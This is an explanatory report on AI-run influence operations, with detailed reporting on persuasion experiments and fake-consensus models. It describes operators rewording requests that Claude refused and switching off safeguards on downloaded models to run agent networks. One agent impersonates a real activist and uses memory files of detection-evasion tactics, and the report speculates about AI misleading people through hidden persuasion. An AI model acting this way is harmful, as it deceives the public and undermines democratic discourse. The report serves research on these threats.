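AI agents can now run an entire influence operation while people do little more than set its aim. But few known operations reached many real people, and those that did mostly worked through institutions people already trusted, such as radio stations and news outlets. The operators of the operation that OpenAI rated highest mainly used AI to write reports for their superiors.

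### From the plan to the progress report

An influence operation has roughly five stages: planning the campaign, inventing people to front it, writing the material, posting it and measuring the response. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of Claude covers nine influence operations, and between them the operators used AI at every stage.

People working for three Iranian state propaganda bodies used Claude for planning. It wrote operating manuals, target lists and ministerial documents that would otherwise have required an office of staff. An election platform that Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul combined census data with millions of Malaysian voter records to let users target divisions over race, religion and royalty in each of the country's 222 constituencies.

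The invented people in influence operations are often just names and AI-generated photographs, but one group, which Anthropic linked to the exiled Iranian opposition movement MEK, had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The group's agents also shared memory files of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so they could keep producing material without a person directing each session.

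Writing is the easiest stage of an influence operation to automate. A single operator in Bangladesh ran a program, fake_news_3.py, that prompted Claude to write 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. A second program scheduled the finished videos on YouTube. The operators of a Chinese campaign described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) sought to automate posting by asking ChatGPT for code that would log in automatically and manage activity across several social media platforms.

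AI also helps operators measure their results, or appear to measure them. The Malaysian platform's dashboards showed millions of likes and views for one senior official, but the platform could generate views itself, and Anthropic could not verify the figures.

Claude refused some requests, and the operators often reworded them or settled for something milder. Many requests gave it no obvious reason to refuse. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) traced two subscriptions, each costing a little over €20 a month, to a coordinator of Russian influence operations in the Central African Republic. OpenAI found that the related ChatGPT accounts had mostly translated and summarised press coverage, as many honest users do.

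### One propaganda site before and after AI

These cases do not show how much AI added, because nobody knows what the same operators would have produced without it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) offers a rare before-and-after comparison, using DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. After that they rewrote them with OpenAI's GPT-3, and published a few with the model's notes still attached. One note said that the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump, in line with the "provided context".

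The site published 22,889 articles between April and November 2023, about 94 a day. After it adopted AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. This comparison leaves out the two months before the change, when the site had slowed down. Including them would make the increase larger.

To measure breadth, the researchers used software to sort the text into 28 topics and calculated an entropy for each article:

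H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article about one topic scores zero, and an article spread evenly over many topics scores high. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so a typical article mixed more topics. This doesn't show that the site as a whole covered more topics, but the site did begin using a wider range of sources, including Russian-language ones that the AI translated.

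In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles no less persuasive than the earlier ones, and the site no less credible. So the operators published more without losing quality, but the study doesn't show that AI made their propaganda more convincing. They also changed their sources when they adopted AI, and may have changed other things, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate AI's effect. The model they used, GPT-3, was far weaker than the models of 2026.

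Most of the extra articles were probably there to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper. The site's main purpose was to pass off more than a dozen carefully invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, as news. People passed on only a handful of stories. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated one of the invented ones, a claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

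### Measuring how far a message spreads

The amount of content an operation produces is a poor measure of its audience, so investigators use the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published in 2020. It rates an operation by how far its content has spread beyond the accounts its operators control.

| Category | How far the content has spread | Example from the 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
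| One | One community on one platform | Posts praising Kenya's energy minister |
| Two | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | The French and Malaysian networks |
| Three | Real communities on several platforms | A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, directed from the United Arab Emirates |
| Four | News media outside social media | A radio operation in the Central African Republic |
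| Five | Celebrities or politicians take it up | A Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | A change of policy, other concrete action or a call for violence | None |

The French network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but did not get past Category Two. Anthropic traced it to an advertising agency that seems to have sold influence to clients. The agency set up about 70 fake news sites, paired them with accounts on X, and added more than 250 accounts to comment on the articles. Claude sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Most of the articles drew little visible response from real people.

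The Malaysian platform ran about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site. Its software made each account behave like an ordinary user for a while before using it in influence operations. One user asked for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Those views might make the prime minister look popular, but they would not show how many people had seen the account's posts. Anthropic found no sign that the platform's content had spread into real communities.

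The ratings involve judgement. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that carried them. By Nimmo's definitions, the operation looks closer to Category Two. The scale also counts the kinds of places a message reaches, not the number of people, so a small radio station can put an operation in Category Four even if it has fewer listeners than a Category Two network has followers.

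### Why a radio station did better than a thousand accounts

Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group, ran the Category Four operation. According to All Eyes on Wagner, Russia's foreign intelligence service now controls the network. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, and told the model to remove anything that sounded machine-written. The station broadcast the material every day, and local news outlets and Telegram channels repeated it. The operators also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists.

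Claude also scored employees' articles, recommended whom to dismiss and drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia.

The station already had an audience before the operator used Claude, as Wagner had set it up in 2017. A new fake account, by contrast, starts with no followers, and much of its early attention comes from other fake accounts. The social media company may delete it before it reaches any real readers. When OpenAI first reported on such operations in 2024, none had got beyond Category Two, according to The Decoder. Nimmo, by then an OpenAI investigator, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI gave operators more material and better translations but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

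The same advantage helped people who used Claude to write for Russian state media, including Sputnik and the television channel RT. In at least one case, their text went out on air. But individual items from an established outlet can still have small audiences. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views.

### False journalists and a real research staff

An operator without its own radio station can try to get into other people's media. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two such attempts.

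OpenAI named one Russian influence operation Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, an invented woman who appeared to run a research organisation in Latin America. The organisation's real managers were in Russia, and its local researchers apparently did not know that. It published more than 60 articles, many of them original research (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). A cruder Russian effort a few weeks earlier had promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies (Constantinescu, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*). Fortune (2026) found that the institute listed experts who had died before it was founded, and one living expert who had not known she was on the list. The institute denies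 that it is a sham.

In Dark Clark's most successful campaign, the operators, by their own account, sent an email in May 2026 posing as Lima's education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. That response raised the operation to Category Five, the first that OpenAI had reported at that level.

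The operators tricked real people into real actions that journalists could then report. They used AI to make some fakes, but most of their requests to ChatGPT were for reports to their superiors. In some of those reports, they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that both operations closely resembled those of "the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

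Dark Clark also got official attention with faked audio. During protests in Bolivia, the group released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied the claim, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. A denial can calm people, but it also shows that the rumour has spread far enough to worry officials.

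The second operation, which OpenAI called Bogus Bylines, used accounts in Iran to write about the country's war with the United States. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. They also generated batches of social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. Because the same people used the same AI for both, this is unusually good evidence that the channel matters more than the writing.

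This finding calls for caution because the articles themselves often drew few comments or reactions. The scale also puts anything that real news media carry in Category Four, so the finding is partly built into the measure. The same is true of the pattern OpenAI saw across 30 operations, in which those that got into real media tended to reach further.

Still, AI may have helped the Iranian operators get their articles into legitimate outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI made the articles sound authentic enough to publish. He thought an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. Better writing can therefore help with distribution, and better AI could make both easier.

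### Campaigns that agents ran themselves

In September 2026, *The New York Times* reported on influence campaigns in which AI did nearly everything, citing American officials and security researchers (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). Iran, China and groups in Israel had used Chinese AI models that anyone can download to create hundreds of agents. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages. In most cases, the operators had turned off the models' safeguards. The officials and researchers considered the campaigns crude.

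The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities. They posted popular memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and criticised the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 accounts followed them in the first half of 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). Most fake accounts attract far fewer followers, but some of these followers may have been fake too, and others may have enjoyed the memes and ignored the politics.

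One of the Israeli cases did worse. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, bought 10,000 accounts for AI agents to run, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents published material both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said their comments had not been very successful. He described the project as defensive research, and the company denies running influence campaigns.

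These cases are strong evidence that labour no longer limits the number of fake accounts. They also show that bans by OpenAI and Anthropic can't stop an operator who runs a downloaded model on private computers, because the operator has no subscription to lose and the model's developer can't read the requests. Social media companies can still look for accounts that behave suspiciously, but agents may get better at behaving like people.

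### Writing for chatbots

Some influence operators have started to write for AI systems. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states. Researchers think its purpose is to get AI chatbots to favour particular election candidates. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a similar attempt by the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which posed as an American think tank. A marketing firm employed by Israel's government set up the institute, which published over 100 unsigned reports in just over a week.

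This could get around the distribution problem. A chatbot already has users who trust it, and a person who would never visit a fake news site might accept the site's claims from a chatbot. Large numbers of articles could then influence people even if no human reads them. The Breakout Scale would not capture this, because it tracks content as it moves between communities and news media, and private answers to individual users leave no record of such movement. It is not yet clear how much these sites change what chatbots tell people.

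### What the companies can't see

Most of this evidence comes from AI companies, which can report only the operations they catch. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a fair sample even of what it caught. It can see operators plan and write, but has to rely on outside research to follow the material after they publish it.

The low ratings may therefore understate what AI can do. Anthropic stopped several operations before they could find an audience, and the best-hidden ones may never appear in a report. An operation that convinced many people without being noticed would look like an ordinary change in public opinion. But operators and the firms that sell these services have good reasons to exaggerate their success, as the Dark Clark reports show.

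Reaching people is also different from persuading them. The Bangladeshi operator aimed invented stories at rural supporters of the Awami League, the party the stories praised. Even if all of them had watched, few would have had a view to change, though the stories might have made them angrier or more likely to vote. A radio listener in Bangui may disbelieve the news or may have already agreed with it.

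The propaganda researcher Renée DiResta makes the same distinction in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). She judges that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns influence public opinion. The evidence on quantity is strong, and the DC Weekly case suggests that campaigns can produce more without lowering quality. To find out whether Radio Lengo Songo changed anyone's mind, researchers would have to survey its listeners and similar people who don't listen, ideally before and after a campaign. Anthropic's ratings do not rest on such surveys. Persuasion experiments do measure changes of opinion, but usually among people who have already agreed to read a message or talk to an AI, whereas most of these operations failed to get people to engage with their messages.

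## How persuasive are AI systems, and is there a ceiling?

In text conversations with paid participants, the best AI systems of 2026 are more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. But most of the effect fades within a year, and the effect nearly disappears when a chatbot has to slip its argument into ordinary conversations. Nobody has found a hard upper limit, but the evidence suggests that a superintelligence would gain more from getting people to talk to it than from arguing better.

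### Conspiracy theories and elections

In most of these experiments, people rate how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, have a text conversation with an AI that argues for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group talks to an AI about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of five points could mean that everyone moved by five, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

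In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could do little to change such beliefs.

Chatbots had less effect on voters choosing a president. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and matched each with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two to three points, and that about a third of the gain remained a month later. The chatbots had more effect on people who opposed their candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey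 and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland shifted opposition supporters by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The effect also reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Views on Trump shifted less, probably because most Americans had spent years forming them, while few had thought much about psychedelics. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, so the experiments don't show what a hidden persuader could do.

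### AI against paid and expert humans

Until recently, AI was roughly level with human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies and found no clear average advantage for either, though results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message, according to the summary by Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

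*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with humans who were paid to persuade. Some of the study's 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Others earned money by persuading quiz takers to choose an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so Claude lowered accuracy by about twice as much. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall.

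The most demanding comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covered nearly 19,000 conversations, most of them about British policy issues. It included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

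| Persuader | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | 13–14 |

The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers estimated each human's effect separately, nobody beat the AI's average.

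AI also raised more money than human canvassers. When people could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who talked to AI gave an average of 21 pence more than a control group. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence.

But these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

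### Opinions and actions

An attacker may want to change what people do, regardless of what they believe. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked almost 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points in another.

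The AI models and strategies that changed the most opinions were not the ones that got the most people to sign a petition. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still increased signing. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause, so an AI that changes almost nobody's mind might still be good at getting supporters to act. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the result may not extend to risky acts such as joining a riot or disobeying an order.

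### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) provides the fullest evidence on what makes AI systems persuasive. In the study, 19 AI models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues.

Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. But the training developers do after a model has learned from a large body of text could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size and released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

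The researchers also trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI in the conversation drafted at least 12 replies, and the trained copy selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for models that anyone can download. A small one rose from about six points to nine, level with the older GPT-4o. For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

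Facts persuaded people more than the psychological techniques the researchers tried. Models told to argue with facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

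The number of claims probably also explains how AI beat the debaters. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. With no limits on speed or length, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and length, it made 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Its superhuman results therefore came from speed and volume, and there was little sign that it understood people better than humans do.

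Giving models personal information, such as someone's age, party and reasons for an opinion, increased their persuasive effect by only 0.4 points on average, and by less than one point with every method. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages tailored to individuals were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are evidence against the common fear that tailoring political messages to each voter's profile makes them much more persuasive. They are weaker evidence about an AI that has read someone's private messages for years, because neither study gave a model nearly that much information.

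### Why accuracy fell

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, fact-checking software rated 81% of the AI models' claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

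The evidence doesn't show that lies persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it said more false things without becoming more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both that study and the election experiments, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Persuasive models more likely make false claims because a model under pressure to produce many facts soon runs out of good ones and starts using doubtful ones.

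In the experiments with debaters, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Within a single conversation, a false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one.

A superintelligence might avoid the trade-off because it would know more true facts that suited its case. It could then mislead people by choosing which facts to mention, and a fact-checker would find no false claims.

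### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

In the experiments so far, participants had agreed to a conversation with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks to become familiar with it. The researchers then split them into three groups for another eight weeks.

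In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. For comparison, the average effect in nine trials on conspiracy beliefs was 0.45. The researchers estimated that the open conversation would have shifted a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, and the hidden persuasion would have shifted it by one. The one-point shift could have been due to chance.

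One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, although participants were paid to use it and the researchers had chosen a subject linked to jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then put an economic news story and a few suggested economic topics on everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never saw the subject mentioned.

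The mentions were also brief, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to make such mentions were no more persuaded than others. The mentions may have persuaded people less than the open conversation partly because their effect faded, since many came weeks before the final survey. But among people who had given the chatbot a chance in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect was still only about 0.1 standard deviations, less than a third of the open conversation's.

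Users rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would probably lose more of them.

The experiment is good evidence about what a company could achieve by quietly changing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because the researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. A better persuader might be able to steer a conversation from holiday plans to politics without it seeming odd.

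### Reasons to expect a ceiling

If the relationship between computing power and persuasion in the 2025 experiments continued, the gain from a larger model would be:

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power ÷ old computing power)

A hundredfold increase in computing power would add about 3.2 points. To add ten, a developer would need about two million times as much. Developers can also make an AI more persuasive in other ways, as the two versions of GPT-4o show. Among models that companies had trained further with their own methods, size had no reliable effect on persuasion.

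The listener's time is a harder limit to overcome. The AI that beat the debaters made about 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. Tripling the number again would mean making a claim every eight seconds, while the listener was also reading and writing replies. The AI already answers in under a second, so making it faster would achieve almost nothing.

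People also have commitments that arguments rarely change. In 2018, Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as doorstep visits, phone calls and leaflets. Their best estimate was that this contact had no average effect on people's choice of candidate in American general elections. By the time of a general election, most voters have a party, know the candidates and hear from both sides. Citing that work, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising at under one percentage point. Lin's chatbots had larger effects, but the experiment guaranteed them a few minutes of each voter's attention.

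People can also lose trust in a persuader. In the quiz experiment, Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the humans, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question. After people had firmly rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its advice 60% of the time, down from 73%. People who had rejected a human's wrong answer were about as willing to follow that person's advice as before. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are also harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased. If many people learned to distrust persuasive AI, it could become less effective even as its skill improved.

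### Reasons to doubt it

Even coached human champions didn't shift opinions by more than about ten points, but AI did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. The best human's results therefore don't show how persuasive a system could be, and we have no other benchmark for that limit.

AI systems could also become somewhat more persuasive with current techniques. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* estimates that the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal data would produce an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. These estimates are based on models from early 2025 or before.

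Another possibility is that a long relationship achieves what a single conversation can't. Repetition alone might not be enough. Suppose each conversation adds two points and half the accumulated effect fades before the next one. The total after many conversations approaches:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 points

The AI could get well past four points only if later conversations worked better than earlier ones or the effects lasted longer. Both could happen if the person came to rely on it for advice or became emotionally attached to it. The eight-week experiment found no sign that the effect grew over time, but it tested only brief mentions of one subject. Nobody seems to have tested months of open political conversation with a chatbot that people trust.

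An AI could also learn from its own successes. The system that chose replies had about 56,000 conversations to learn from, whereas hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Ordinary users don't rate their opinions before and after a conversation, so a company would have to infer whether its chatbot had persuaded them from what they later said, bought or signed. These inferences would be much less reliable than ratings, but the company could make a great many of them. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the experiments with debaters, does not share most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use them with the recorded results to train persuasive AI.

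There is probably a ceiling on how much one text conversation can change a stranger's opinion, and it may not be far above the best results of 2026. The case for a ceiling on persuasion over a long relationship is much weaker, because there is little evidence about it.

### From one conversation to a whole public

Tadepalli argues that if superhuman persuasion were available to every campaign and intelligence agency, we should see it working by now, and finds no evidence that it is. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly suggests that turning the ability to persuade into real-world influence may be harder. A simple calculation shows why:

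average shift = effect on people who talk × share of the public reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a conversation shifts people's views by two points, half of that effect lasts, and 5% of the public has such a conversation. The average lasting shift across the public is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05 points. If half the public has such a conversation, the average rises to 0.5 points.

| What changes | Effect on people who talk | Share reached | Share that lasts | Average shift |
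|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 points | 5% | 50% | 0.05 points |
| The whole effect lasts | 2 points | 5% | 100% | 0.1 points |
| The AI is as persuasive as the best combination estimated in 2025 | 15.9 points | 5% | 50% | 0.4 points |
| Half the public is reached | 2 points | 50% | 50% | 0.5 points |
| Greater reach and the more persuasive AI | 15.9 points | 50% | 50% | 4 points |

Reach has the most room to grow. Expanding it from 5% of the population to everyone would multiply the result by twenty, while making the effect permanent would only double it. Reach is also what a superintelligence would most plausibly change. Many copies of an AI could talk to a whole population at once, in every language, and people would have a reason to talk to them because they would be useful.

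Part of that reach already exists. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). But the calculation counts people as reached only if they have a persuasive conversation about the subject. In late September 2026, weeks before the US midterms, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Some campaigns have tried to start the conversation themselves by having AI text with voters, according to *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026).

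The three factors also affect each other. The first 5% of people to talk to a persuasive AI would probably be the most willing, so the average effect could fall as the AI reached more reluctant people. If two rivals reached the same people with equally good AI, much of their effect would cancel out. Half is also a high estimate of how much of the effect lasts. In the experiments with debaters, only about 14% of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. At that rate, the 0.5 points would fall to 0.14, which could still decide a very close vote but would not win over a hostile public.

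Reach matters much less in a scenario like *AI 2027*, where the AI needs to persuade only a few powerful people who already consult it for hours a day. Its success then depends on how far it can sway one person over months on a decision with serious consequences. The experiments provide little evidence of this, since they mostly measured average changes among strangers who had little to lose by changing their minds.

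## Can fake consensus change what a whole public believes?

Fake consensus can probably change how people behave in a small community, or what they say about a question they have hardly considered. There is much less reason to think it could change what a whole public believes. In the best field study of a real campaign, researchers found no meaningful effect on opinions or votes, though people ran that campaign by hand and most users in the study rarely saw it. A far more capable attacker might do better by controlling the AI assistants the public already consults. It could also benefit from a general loss of trust without having to persuade anyone.

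### How a swarm would work

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the mechanism. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

Such a swarm might first join online communities and behave like ordinary members. Its agents would then raise the same idea among, say, gardeners, churchgoers and football fans, in the style of each group, and like one another's posts. They could also run millions of small tests to find the wording that drew the best response. This would create synthetic consensus, a false appearance of independent agreement. Someone who met the idea in three unconnected places might conclude that most people held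 it.

Fake consensus exploits people's habit of trusting an answer more when several others agree on it, which usually serves them well. Suppose three people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and all three give you the same answer. If they worked it out separately, and you know nothing else about the question, the odds that they are right are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1. If two of them copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1. A swarm of fake accounts makes one opinion look like many independent ones, so even people who aren't gullible can give it too much weight.

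Parts of this already exist in the campaigns that AI agents have run. But Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims", which depend on how social media companies, politicians and the news media behave. In an earlier draft from 2025, they expected people to keep steering swarms in the near term. Swarms that improve themselves through constant testing are still largely a forecast, and so is their ability to change what a whole public believes.

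Some experimental evidence suggests that agreement among AI agents affects people's opinions. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people discuss questions in a group chat with three agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest when all three agents disagreed with them. The effect was smaller and less consistent on questions of value, which include most political disputes. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held their own views more firmly. A more capable swarm of agents would presumably avoid sounding scripted, but it would still have less influence on questions of value.

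### A hundred people in a square

Small changes in how many people seem to be taking part can have very large effects. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) provides the standard model. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until everyone is rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first rioter would act alone.

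An attacker could repair that gap with one convincing fake participant. At each step:

real people taking part = number of people whose threshold is at most (real people already taking part + fakes)

The first rioter and the fake one make two rioters, so both people with a threshold of 2 join. There are then four, which brings in the people with thresholds of 3 and 4, and so on.

| Thresholds of the 100 people | Fakes | Real people who join |
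|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 0 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 1 | 100 |

A fake account that has spent a year becoming someone's friend might influence them more than a stranger would. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man will riot only if at least half the crowd does, and 48 of 100 people are rioting. He would stay out if he counted everyone equally, but 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd have joined, and he gives friends twice the weight of strangers. The weighted proportion is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins.

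The model leaves out a great deal. People have only two choices, and in the simple version everyone can see everyone else. When Granovetter added friendships to the crowd in which all 100 people riot, the most common result was a single rioter. The attacker also has to know where the gap is. People may respond to the share of others taking part rather than the number, in which case the number of fakes needed grows in proportion to the public. To look like 1% of the public, an attacker needs one fake in a crowd of 100 but about half a million in a population of 50 million. On social media nobody sees the whole public, so the fakes' share of what each person sees probably matters more.

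Real people also don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each simulated person a small chance of acting against their threshold. In crowds of 100 close to a tipping point, only 25% of riots spread to nearly everyone when people followed their thresholds exactly, but all of them did with the added randomness. A missing person in the chain matters much less in such a crowd, because somebody eventually acts against their threshold. Adding one fake person also matters much less, because the riot would probably have spread anyway.

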